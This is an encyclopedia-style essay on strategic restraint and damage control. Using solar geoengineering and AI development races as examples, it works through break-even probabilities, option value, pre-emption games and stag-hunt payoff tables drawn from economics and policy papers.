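# Strategic restraint and damage control: when to step in early although no early move is good

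## The choice when every early move is bad

Strategic restraint means not taking a dangerous step that one could take, in the hope that it happens later, more safely or never. Because others may not wait, a government or company that has held back may have to decide whether to step in by acting early itself to reduce the harm it expects from someone else's haste. This is damage control, which seeks a less bad result when the government or company thinks the best one is out of reach. The problem comes up with nuclear weapons, climate engineering, biology and advanced AI. It has no founding text, and the arguments about it come from economics, game theory, ethics and the study of war.

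Solar geoengineering is a convenient example. Aircraft would release fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight back into space. According to *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026), a scenario study from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, this could lower global temperatures within months, but it would remove no carbon dioxide from the air and its effects would be uneven. It also looks cheap. In *Thinking about SG* (2018), the economist Martin Weitzman roughly estimated that offsetting this century's projected warming would cost eight billion dollars a year, and he thought any determined country with even a medium-sized economy could do it alone if nobody opposed it.

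Suppose, as Weitzman does, that the world has grown hotter and that heat and a changed monsoon are ruining Indian agriculture. Under pressure from voters, the government decides to cool the planet with solar geoengineering rather than wait for emissions to fall. Most other governments think it is too soon to deploy the technology, and many already hold that view. Mary Church, who campaigns against the technology, reports in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (2026) that the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment in April 2026. *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science office, says the UK government does not favour deployment either. Weitzman calls this a "free-driver" problem. Countries free-ride on each other's emission cuts because cuts are expensive, but cooling is so cheap that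 the country that wants the most of it sets the level for everyone.

Weitzman probably made acting alone sound too easy. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) looked at a programme that cools the planet by 1°C by midcentury. It would need a hundred or more specialised aircraft, which only ten states could manage, and they think that only the United States and China could carry it through against outside pressure. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) also reports a finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the planet's temperature. So the hasty country may well have to be a great power, which makes it harder to stop, but everyone else still faces the same choice.

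For a careful government that could fly the aircraft too, the outcomes rank like this:

1. Nobody acts early (best).
2. A careful actor acts early, with modest doses, open monitoring and a plan for winding down (bad).
3. A reckless actor acts early, without any of that (worst).

People who think early use is a mistake hold this ranking, but the hasty country does not share it. Weitzman gives one reason for caution by treating too much cooling as a riskier error than too little.

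The size of the gaps between outcomes matters as much as their order. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, gives an example with made-up numbers in an essay on slowing AI development. Two countries could each rush to build superintelligent AI. The eventual risk of human extinction is 10% if neither rushes, 50% if one's own country builds it first, and 60% if the rival does. Getting there first therefore cuts the risk by ten percentage points if the rival is certain to rush, but adds forty if the rival would have waited. The break-even probability, which is how likely the rival must be to rush before stepping in does less expected harm than holding back, depends on those gaps.

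All this assumes that the careful programme replaces the reckless one. If both go ahead, the dangers may add up. Carlsmith points out that two AI projects could fail for different reasons, so joining a race adds to the risk from the rival. Holding back can then be the better move even when the rival is certain to rush.

### What makes the choice hard

The problem arises only when persuasion has failed or seems to have failed, the step is hard to undo, and intervening does harm of its own.

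While persuasion still has a real chance, it is sensible to keep talking rather than settle for the middle outcome. Persuasion can seem to have failed when it hasn't, because a government that announces a launch date may be bargaining. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this doubt about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They decline to say what a country should do if its rival were certain to race no matter what, because they think no real rival is certain to. They add that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race. If they are right, people will often believe that persuasion has failed when it has not, and their belief will help make it fail.

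Stratospheric cooling isn't easy to undo, so the other countries can't easily let the hasty country try it, watch the results and press it to stop once damage appears. If the programme stopped before carbon dioxide levels had come down, temperatures would rise fast, an effect known as termination shock. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* lists this among the familiar objections. Some years in, even governments that had opposed the programme might prefer that it continue.

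If stepping in were harmless, a government would do it on the slightest suspicion. A few measures are nearly harmless. The Centre for Future Generations argues that independent monitoring of who is doing what in the atmosphere is useful whatever position a country takes on cooling, so a government can start before settling how likely a launch is. Most measures would do more harm. *Unilateral deployment: could a country change the global climate?*, published by the sunlight-reflection information site SRM360, mentions economic sanctions, diplomatic isolation, rival deployments by other countries and perhaps military strikes as possible answers to a lone deployment. Whether research is harmless is disputed. By Church's account, a United Nations Environment Programme paper of May 2026 concluded that the science does not support solar geoengineering as a viable climate solution, but still called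 for more research. She objects that research makes the technology look normal and speeds its development, so on her view even preparing to step in does some harm.

### Four answers

A government in this position can keep its own aircraft on the ground, continue arguing against the launch, and accept that it may fail to prevent it. Or it can join in, either by starting a more careful programme first or by taking a share in the hasty one and improving it from within.

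A state can also try to stop the others from deploying solar geoengineering, by threat, sabotage or force. *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, 2018) examines one such method, counter-geoengineering, which means releasing a warming agent or physically disrupting the cooling. Any state that could credibly threaten to do this would in effect hold a veto over deployment, though the technical obstacles are substantial. The remaining option is to limit the damage without joining or preventing the launch, for instance by tracking the particles and helping countries whose rains fail.

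Real policies mix restraint and damage control. For example, Carlsmith notes that an AI developer that drops out of the race can still do safety research that everyone may use.

### Second best

Even if everyone ought to hold back, it doesn't follow that each of us ought to hold back whatever the others do. In "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a related result. They showed that when something blocks one condition of an ideal economy, keeping to the remaining conditions need not be best, even where that is still possible. In the textbook ideal, for example, every good sells at its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. If one industry breaks that rule and nobody can correct it, holding all the other industries to the rule may not be the best policy.

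*A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) quotes Lancaster's illustration, which has three sectors. One is competitive, one is a monopoly that nobody can change, and one is a monopoly whose price the government regulates. The best regulated price is generally above marginal cost. For example, if the two monopolies compete for the same customers, the high price at the unchangeable monopoly drives too many of them to the regulated firm. A somewhat higher regulated price sends some of them back, but it also creates a new distortion against the competitive sector, so the best price balances the two effects.

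The mathematics applies to more than prices. Someone wants to make F(x₁, …, xₙ) as large as possible, subject to a limit G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0. At the best point, Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ for every i, where Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the rates at which F and G change with xᵢ. The rate at which the person would be willing to trade one thing for another therefore equals the rate at which the limit allows the trade. If an obstacle forces F₁/Fₙ = k·G₁/Gₙ, with k different from 1, the other equalities generally fail as well at the new best point.

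In the cooling case, the ideal might have three parts: no country deploys, no country builds the aircraft, and no country develops the means to counteract someone else's cooling. If one country deploys, it doesn't follow that the rest do best by keeping to the other two rules, or that they should drop them. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019) extends the theorem well beyond economics but argues that political theorists read too much into it. The surprising departures from the ideal arise only under specific conditions, and with some kinds of obstacle the right adjustment is the one people would expect. The theorem therefore removes one quick argument for holding back but doesn't supply an argument for stepping in.

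An example of Amartya Sen's, which Wiens repeats, gives some reason to distrust half-measures. A person who prefers red wine to white may like either better than a mixture of the two. Similarly, a timid intervention could turn out worse than either a full one or none.

### Compared with what, and how early

Stepping in reduces harm only if the result is better than what would have happened had the actor held back. Suppose the careful country launches first and the damage is modest. That is a success if the hasty government would otherwise have gone ahead recklessly, but if sanctions would have stopped it, the careful country has replaced the best outcome with the bad one. The two cases look the same afterwards because the careful country acted before the hasty government showed what it would do.

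The same uncertainty underlies the distinction writers on war draw between pre-emptive and preventive action. Pre-emptive action answers an attack that is about to happen. The textbook case is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, though historians still argue about how close an attack was. Preventive action uses force or sabotage against a threat that is expected to grow, as when Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981.

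Stopping someone from developing a technology is almost always preventive rather than pre-emptive, because a laboratory or an aircraft factory is not an attack. A government that pre-empts can at least point to troop movements, while one that acts preventively has to forecast both what the rival will build and what it will do with it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of an AI race, because states that believe the winner could dominate them have a reason to strike before anyone wins.

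### Two games

Whether persuasion can still work depends a good deal on why the other side won't wait. Game theorists use two simple models in which A and B each choose whether to hold back or go ahead. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

The prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to set out the pro-racing view they reject:

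| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes ahead** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by going ahead and 3 by waiting. If B goes ahead, A gets 2 by going ahead and 0 by waiting. So A goes ahead either way, B reasons identically, and each gets 2 when both could have had 3. Promises don't help, since each side gains by breaking them. The players need an agreement that changes the payoffs through inspection and penalties.

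The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while any of them can leave his post and catch a hare alone. Lowering the payoff for going ahead alone from 4 to 2 is enough to produce it:

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A goes ahead** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A does better by matching B, whether B waits or goes ahead. Either pattern is stable once both expect it. Carlsmith argues that AI development may look more like this than like a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that builds a catastrophic technology first also suffers the catastrophe. In that case, careless claims that a rival is certain to defect are harmful because they can be self-fulfilling and start a race.

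In a revised table, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because of the added danger, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead in AI may not bring domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing still never does worse than waiting. It does equally well if the rival waits, and gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. They add that the risks may be bad enough to shift the payoffs further against racing. Their argument needs some shift like this, because the game is a stag hunt only if racing alone is worse than waiting together.

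Reassurance can be enough in a stag hunt, and it is also the aim of "strategic restraint" in a narrower sense used in international relations. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry applied the term to a strong state, typically the winner of a major war, that binds itself through alliances and institutions so that weaker states need not fear domination or abandonment. His leading example is the United States after 1945. Restraint in this sense limits a state's power in general, whereas restraint over geoengineering or AI means holding back from one dangerous step, which a weak actor can do as well as a strong one.

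Some actors fit neither game. Carlsmith describes one who does not believe in the danger at all. Such an actor goes ahead whatever the others do, so reassurance does not change his choice. He also would not prefer a world in which everyone waits, so he has no reason to join a treaty unless it comes with outside rewards or threats.

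## How sure one must be that others will go ahead, and when to wait

A careful government seldom knows whether its rival would go ahead regardless of what others did, so it has to estimate the chance that the rival would and compare it with the break-even probability. In the simplest case, one line of algebra gives the break-even probability.

### The break-even probability

Let N be the harm if nobody rushes, C the harm if the careful actor goes first, and R the harm if the reckless actor does, with N < C < R. Let q be the probability that the reckless actor will go ahead even if the careful one holds back. Suppose at first that a careful actor who steps in always goes first, and that this ends the reckless programme.

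Stepping in then does harm C whatever the rival had in mind. Holding back does harm R with probability q and harm N otherwise, which averages out at qR + (1 − q)N. Stepping in does less expected harm when C is smaller than that average, which is the same as saying

q > (C − N)/(R − N).

With Carlsmith's made-up extinction risks of 10%, 50% and 60% for N, C and R, the threshold is (50 − 10)/(60 − 10), so the government has to be more than 80% sure. Carlsmith doesn't calculate any thresholds. This one and those below are calculated from his illustrative numbers, and they help show how the quantities depend on each other, but they aren't estimates of any real risk.

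| Extinction risk | Rival would have waited | Rival would have gone ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10% | 60% |
| **Step in** | 50% | 50% |

A needless intervention adds four times as much risk as a needed one removes, so the government does better to intervene only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will rush. At 70%, which many officials would call knowing, it still does better to hold back, because the risk is 45% if it holds back and 50% if it intervenes.

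The threshold depends heavily on C. If the careful country could get its own risk down to 30%, it would need to be only 40% sure that its rival would go ahead. If it were barely safer than its rival, at 58%, it would need to be 96% sure. The case for acting early might be stronger for cooling the planet than for AI. If careful cooling did 2 units of harm, reckless cooling 10 and no cooling none, a careful government would need to be only 20% sure. Two officials who agree about the hasty government's intentions can thus disagree about whether to launch first, because they disagree about how much harm a careful programme would prevent.

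### If the careful actor might lose

So far we have assumed that the careful actor always wins. Suppose instead that it wins a two-sided race only with probability *w*, and that having two competitors raises the risk by *a* points, for instance because both cut corners or because their projects could fail for different reasons.

If the rival would have waited, stepping in still gives a risk of 50%. If the rival goes ahead anyway, the risk is 50% when the careful actor wins and 60% when it loses, plus a, which comes to 60 − 10w + a. Comparing this with holding back gives a new condition:

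q > 40/(40 + 10w − a).

With w = 1 and a = 0 this is the old 80%. Less favourable assumptions push it up quickly.

| Chance of winning the race (w) | No added risk | 2 points added | 5 points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 83% | 89% |
| 75% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| 50% | 89% | 93% | never |
| 25% | 94% | 99% | never |

"Never" means that stepping in does not reduce the risk even if the rival is certain to rush. This happens once a reaches 10w, because the danger of having two racers then fully offsets the benefit of possibly beating the worse one. If the chance of winning is even, a reaches this threshold at five points.

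Research on patent races can help a government estimate w, though the two problems are not identical. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed that a firm with a tiny head start can sometimes drive its rivals out altogether, depending on whether a firm that has fallen behind can leapfrog into the lead. If leapfrogging is impossible, w is close to 1 for a careful actor that is already ahead, while one that is behind has little hope of helping by joining. If leapfrogging is possible, an early lead is a weaker predictor of who will finish first. A head start probably discourages states less than firms, because a firm that quits loses only money, while a state that expects the winner to dominate it may keep going despite poor odds.

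### Caring about who wins

The thresholds above are based only on the risk of extinction. Carlsmith's argument for rushing when a rival is certain to rush also includes a preference about what the world will be like if humanity survives.

To apply the formula, we can give extinction a harm of 100, a surviving world led by one's own country a harm of 0, and one led by the rival a harm of h. Carlsmith supposes that if neither rushes, the resulting order lies somewhere between those two surviving worlds in value, so we can use h/2 for its harm. Then N becomes 10 + 0.45h, C stays at 50 and R becomes 60 + 0.4h. If living under the rival is a fifth as bad as extinction (h = 20), the threshold falls from 80% to 63%. With h = 50, it is 37%. If h is above about 89, the country would go ahead even if it knew its rival would wait, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

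Much of that fall comes from disliking a shared world rather than fearing a rival-led one. If the country values sharing as much as leading and objects only to being dominated, the threshold is 69% with h = 20 and 57% with h = 50. A government that says it is acting purely in self-defence should therefore demand more evidence that its rival will go ahead than one that also wants to be in charge.

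Carlsmith's example comes from his March 2026 essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. In it, he worries that some kinds of restraint could let authoritarian countries catch up and, in the extreme, achieve permanent military and economic dominance. He thinks advocates of slowing down have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off, though he does not try to settle how it compares with the danger of losing control of AI. On his view, h is not zero, but he gives no figure for it.

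### When preparing changes the rival's mind

The formula treats q as a fixed fact about the rival that the careful actor only has to estimate. But rivals watch each other, so a government that prepares to step in may make the other side more likely to go ahead.

Say q starts at 50%. Holding back then carries a risk of 35%, well below the 50% from stepping in. The government nevertheless starts a crash programme as a precaution. Its rival notices and speeds up, and q rises to 85%. Holding back now carries a risk of 52.5%, so stepping in, still at 50%, has become the better choice. Yet the country's risk is 15 points higher than if it had never started the programme. The government will miss this if it only reapplies the formula at each stage. It has to compare whole plans from the start, including what its preparations will do to q.

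At q = 85% stepping in is slightly better than doing nothing, but if an offer of mutual inspection could bring q down to 75%, holding back would give 47.5% and be the better choice again. In this example, each point off q lowers extinction risk by half a point, so lowering q by twenty points reduces the risk as much as certain victory over a rival who was bound to rush.

If the careful actor steps in, that might also provoke a rival to join a race that it would otherwise have stayed out of. With w = 50% and a = 2, the threshold rises only from 93% to 94% even if the rival is certain to do so, because most of the damage from a needless intervention comes from the careful actor's own rush.

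### Waiting to find out

Besides stepping in now or holding back for good, a government can wait until its rival's intentions are clearer and step in only if it has to.

Suppose q is 90%, well above the simple threshold. Acting now gives a risk of 50%, and never acting gives 55%. If the government waits, there is a 10% chance that the rival holds back, and the risk is then 10%. Otherwise the government steps in late, at some risk L above 50%. The total risk of waiting, in percent, is 0.9L + 1, which is below 50% if L is below about 54.4%. So even at 90% confidence, waiting is better if the delay raises the risk of stepping in by less than about 4.4 percentage points.

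| Confidence that the rival will go ahead (q) | Waiting is better if the late risk (L) is below |
|---|---|
| 80% | 60.0% |
| 90% | 54.4% |
| 95% | 52.1% |
| 99% | 50.4% |

At 80% the government can wait until stepping in is practically useless, since the risk from leaving the rival alone is also 60%. At 99% it can barely delay at all.

Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open option value, or quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed the idea for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Developers can build later if they leave the land alone now, but they can't restore the wilderness if they build now and regret it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument with two periods. Someone who expects to learn the true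 benefits before the second period should value leaving the land alone at

first-period benefit + E[max(benefit of preserving, benefit of building)],

where E means the average over what they might learn. Someone who ignores the chance to learn uses max(E[preserving], E[building]) for the second term. The first version is never smaller, because a person who chooses after finding out can always pick what they would have picked beforehand. The difference between the two is the option value.

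Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck arrived at the same quantity by studying business investment, in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). Fisher illustrates their reasoning with a factory that costs $1,000 to build and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year the price will be permanently either $150 or $50, with even odds. At a 10% discount rate, building now has an expected profit of $100 in today's money, so it passes the ordinary investment test. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen raises the expected profit to about $295. The owner gives up a year's sales but avoids building a factory that would lose money if the price fell.

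The same comparison applies to the race, with harms in place of profits. Let L be 52%. If the government waited but learned nothing, its best choice next year would still be to step in, at a risk of 52%, so it would do better to step in today at 50%. If waiting reveals what the rival intends, the expected risk of waiting falls from 52% to 47.8%. That 4.2-point reduction is the option value, and it is enough to make waiting better than stepping in today.

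In its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, the OECD bases the argument for waiting on irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, as well as uncertainty. It also notes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the harm the policy is meant to prevent. A careful government therefore has reasons both to wait and to act, because it can't easily undo its own early launch or the rival's. Fisher stresses that postponing has value only if one learns in the meantime and can still choose afterwards.

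Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher's model also assumes that information arrives over time whatever the decision-maker does, which they call "independent learning". This assumption doesn't fit rivals neatly, because their plans may depend on what the careful actor is doing. It doesn't fit some physical facts either. A government could watch another government for ten years and still not find out how the stratosphere responds to a large release of particles.

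Warnings can fail too. With q = 90% and L = 52%, waiting is better only if the chance of missing a real launch until it is too late is below about 31%. An agency that would probably spot a fleet of special aircraft might not spot a secret improvement in an AI algorithm, so the case for waiting is stronger for technologies that are easier to detect.

### Knowing too little, then controlling too little

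Option value favours waiting, but L changes over time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can control a technology early on, when they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) quotes his warning that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In the race example, the government starts with poor knowledge of q, C and R. As it learns more about them, L rises towards R, and once L reaches R, the knowledge is no use.

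Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. If a leading developer paused and outside progress continued at that pace, a rogue developer with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years. One with a hundredth would need about four and a half. The estimated halving time ranges from five to fourteen months, so the developer with a tenth of the computing power could need anywhere from about one and a half to four years. Carlsmith adds that a pause might slow this progress, whereas AI systems that do research could speed it up. A government that waits therefore can't know exactly how long it has before others catch up.

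The political means of control may disappear as well. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines which events and changes in AI development would make it harder for governments to restrain the technology later, if they decided to.

Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the remedies. He recommended keeping several technical options open and preferring choices that people can correct, such as many small units over a few huge ones that need special infrastructure. Such measures keep L low, so a government can wait without losing its chance to act. One example would be building an inspection system before anyone agrees to a pause. Carlsmith makes a related suggestion for AI. He would have regulators review each new stage of development rather than make a single decision after a single pause,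 and perhaps adjust their safety standards if unapproved projects were catching up.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the dilemma of late control is real but not crippling. Many new technologies cause harm in familiar ways, through known pollutants or energy use, so regulators can foresee a good deal. In aviation and nuclear power, they can build several layers of protection into a few facilities run by competent organisations. Elsewhere they have often acted late and still caught up, as they did with car pollution after millions of dirty cars were already on the road.

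That record is less reassuring than it might seem. The article counts late regulation as a success only where natural systems do not collapse suddenly or change irreversibly, and the present problem is difficult because it involves a step that is hard to undo. It also finds that regulators struggle most with newly discovered kinds of harm, risks that depend on how people and governments react, and broad, loosely defined capabilities. Advanced AI arguably has all of these features. The physical effects of cooling might be easier to foresee than the political ones.

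Waiting can also do harm when nobody rushes, because delaying safe and powerful AI leaves the world exposed for longer to other dangers that such AI might have reduced. Carlsmith puts the background risk of existential catastrophe from other causes at roughly 0.1% a year, and an average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year. On these figures, a further year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. According to Carlsmith, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considered only the interests of people alive today and found that even a well-run pause should last a few years at most. In Bostrom's analysis, how fast the risk from AI falls matters more than how high it is, so living people have little reason to wait if the risk is 99% but hardly falling. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and thinks a delay of at least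 a few years would probably be worthwhile.

In the example above, a loss of 0.1 points hardly matters, since it lowers the highest acceptable value of L only from 54.4% to 54.3%. The larger danger for a government that waits is that its rival will use the time.

### The fear of being second

In a pre-emption game, each player would like to act late but fears that the other will act first. Suppose two firms can adopt a new machine that gets cheaper every year. The best year to go first is year 10, when doing so earns 12. Going first earns 1 less for each year earlier, and going second always earns 4. If one firm plans to move in year 10, the other can move in year 9 and earn 11 instead of 4. The first firm can foresee this and plans for year 8 instead, and so on back to year 2, when going first earns 4, the same as going second, so neither firm gains by moving earlier.

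*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed that the threat of pre-emption evens out the two firms' profits in this way, with one exception. If being first brings only a small gain, both firms can adopt late, at the time that suits them best together, and neither has a reason to move earlier. In the example, this would be possible if adopting together in year 12 earned each firm 13, because no earlier solo move earns as much. If it earned each only 9, one of them would adopt earlier. The equal-profit result holds for two firms but not, in general, for larger groups.

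Uncertainty can strengthen the case for waiting, even between competitors. In the two-firm model of *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, if demand is volatile enough, the only equilibrium is for both firms to invest together at the date that is best for society. The value of waiting can therefore outweigh the fear of being second.

Models of this kind usually assume that a failed investment hurts only the investor. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, changes that assumption. Two identical countries are racing to deploy AGI, in a paper that first circulated in December 2025. V is what the AGI is worth if it is safe, I is the cost of deploying it and π is the chance that it is safe. If it isn't, each country suffers damage D, no matter who deployed it. The country that comes second gets a share S of the prize, which Tan expects to be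 close to zero. The expected payoffs are:

- first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is identical in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. A country prefers to go first whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where rational countries deploy even though they expect to lose.

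For example, suppose S is 0, π is 50%, I is 10 and D is 100. A country then prefers going first when V is above 20, but deployment is worthwhile only when V is above 120. At V = 60, going first has an expected payoff of −30 and going second has one of −50, so both countries race even though each expects a loss. If D doubles to 200, the lower threshold stays at 20 and the upper one rises to 220. Tan concludes that a larger shared catastrophe does not deter the race but widens the range of V in which countries race irrationally from society's point of view. (His proof subtracts the two thresholds in the wrong order, but the gap does grow.) He expects even a serious AI accident to change little unless it leads governments to alter the payoffs.

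The weak point in Tan's comparison is that his countries can choose only between being first and being second, and cannot both keep waiting. In the terms used earlier, he sets q at 100%. He defends this by saying that he describes a race already under way, in which the opponent accelerates by default. He contrasts this with a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the period before a race begins, which found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first.

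The result changes if a country is unsure whether its rival will deploy. Suppose V is still 60 and the outcome is worth 0 if neither country deploys. Deploying first is worth −30, while holding back is worth −50 if the rival deploys and 0 if it doesn't, so a country should deploy only if the probability that its rival will deploy, q, is above 60%. The threshold rises to 80% with D = 200 and 96% with D = 1,000. So a bigger catastrophe does deter deployment as long as the rival might hold back. Joint waiting may even be worth more than 0, because Tan assumes that AGI becomes safer the longer researchers work on safety. His model is better evidence of what happens once each country expects the other to deploy than of whether they should expect it.

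Tan also considers a country that thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. This gives it an additional reason to go first, which he calls the "saviour premium". The premium equals D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. It is the same as R − C in the break-even formula, the harm that a careful actor prevents by beating a reckless one. If the country thinks its own chance of safety is 50% and its rival's 40%, with D = 100 the premium is 10, enough in the example to make it deploy an AGI worth nothing rather than come second. The premium grows with D, so if the rival is certain to go ahead, the more such a country fears disaster, the stronger its motive to race. Although the two countries can't both be the safer one, both can have this motive at once, because it depends on what each believes.

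Tan acknowledges that he assumes identical countries, equally exposed to disaster, and a fixed speed of learning about safety. He thinks the cancellation would still hold with more than two players. The winner-takes-all assumption matters at least as much, because the pressure to go first weakens as S rises. In the example, guaranteeing the second country a share of about 45.5% would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both countries together. Tan also proposes that whoever deploys an uncertified system should forfeit a deposit. Ideally the deposit would be twice D, but he concedes that nobody could post that much.

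*Racing to Ruin* (2026) also models a disaster that everyone shares, focusing on how far firms push the technology before they stop. Firms can stop in this model, but strategic competition still leads them to take excessive risks.

Tan expects better monitoring to encourage waiting early in a race, when a leader who can see that its rival is years away has no reason to hurry. Close to the finish, it could encourage haste instead, because a laggard who sees that it is about to lose may deploy an unsafe system first. Extra information never makes the expected result worse in Arrow and Fisher's problem, where one person decides alone, but it can when there are rivals. A government that plans to wait for more information therefore also has to consider what its rival will learn.

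## The case for holding back

Waiting can also help a side because a rival that can see nobody has started a crash programme has less reason to start one itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rest much of their case against racing to AGI on this effect, and they argue from national self-interest.

### Whether a rival is bound to go ahead

Many officials would object that once a rival is racing, most of the danger exists whatever their own country does, so joining in adds a little risk and makes it much less likely that the rival will dominate them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this objection themselves. They leave open whether it would hold against a rival that was certain to race, because they think no real rival is certain to. They add that a country that holds back still has other ways to stop a rival.

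They support the claim that no rival is certain to race by pointing out that the world was not yet in an AGI race when they wrote in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many of the best models were free to download. They also cite a 2025 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment showed China pursuing such a race. Evidence like this dates quickly. It also shows only that a race had not begun, which is weaker than showing that a determined government could be persuaded not to start one.

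They think restraint influences a rival mostly by changing what it believes. If a country races, its rival may conclude that it must race too or be dominated, and that mutual restraint was never possible. They are less sure that racing changes the rival's real incentives. Carlsmith also warns that predictions of defection can be self-fulfilling, and adds that mutual restraint becomes more likely as each side signals more credibly that it will do its part.

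The other ways to stop a rival are deterrence, about which they are undecided, and cooperation, which they favour because it is unlikely to make war more likely. Cooperation would need verification, meaning ways to check that everyone is keeping an agreement, and enforcement, meaning penalties that make breaking it a bad bargain. To reflect what cooperation could add, their final payoff table raises the value of waiting together from 3 to 5. The game is then a true stag hunt:

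| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A goes ahead** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

With these payoffs, A does better by holding back if it thinks B is more than one-third likely to do the same. The paper warns that only the order of the numbers matters, so the one-third figure isn't an estimate. A bigger difficulty is that the two extra points depend on inspections and penalties that nobody has yet set up, and the paper concedes that there are few concrete proposals for effective enforcement. Without those two points, racing never does worse than holding back, as in the paper's earlier table.

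They also argue that racing undermines the safety research that is supposed to make it tolerable. If racing doubles the speed of progress, each generation of AI is in use for half as long before the next replaces it, so researchers learn less about safety at every level of capability. Tests for dangerous abilities are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a system fails one. This is a good reason not to start a race but a weaker reason to leave one, because new generations will keep arriving quickly if the others carry on.

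Carlsmith distinguishes dropping out of a race from "burning a lead", in which a developer that is well ahead uses some of its lead to work on safety without falling behind. A developer that drops out slows down even though others will overtake it. According to Carlsmith, it might do this because the risks of continuing are too high, to take a little pressure off everyone else, or to follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow, even if it doesn't expect them to. It might also decide that it must not be the one to destroy humanity, even if someone else is going to do it anyway. This last reason holds even if nobody else changes course, whereas taking pressure off others is worthwhile only if they respond. Carlsmith admits that whoever stays in the race still poses the danger the developer wanted to avoid.

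### How much one actor's restraint achieves

Economists have tried to model how much rivals would respond. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, describes three AI companies advancing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Reaching the final stage earlier improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company wipes out all three.

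When all three companies race, they spend 50% of their computing power on this research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets how strongly the prize attracts the companies so that they choose 50% when racing. He presents the numbers as illustrative. Under a rule that bound all three companies and served their joint interest, they would spend 0.06% of their computing power on this research, finish in 69 months and run a 6% risk.

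If only one company cut its research to 0.06%, the other two would slow from 50% to 35% and the risk would fall to 57%. That is 27% of what the common rule achieves. Milder restraint has a similar relative effect:

| Research share of the restrained company | Rivals' research share | Risk if one company holds back | Risk if all three do | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
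| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

So one company out of three achieves a bit less than a third of the benefit, mostly through its own absence rather than its influence. If the other two had carried on at 50%, Gan's formula would still give a risk of about 61%, so their slowing accounts for only about four of the 18 points.

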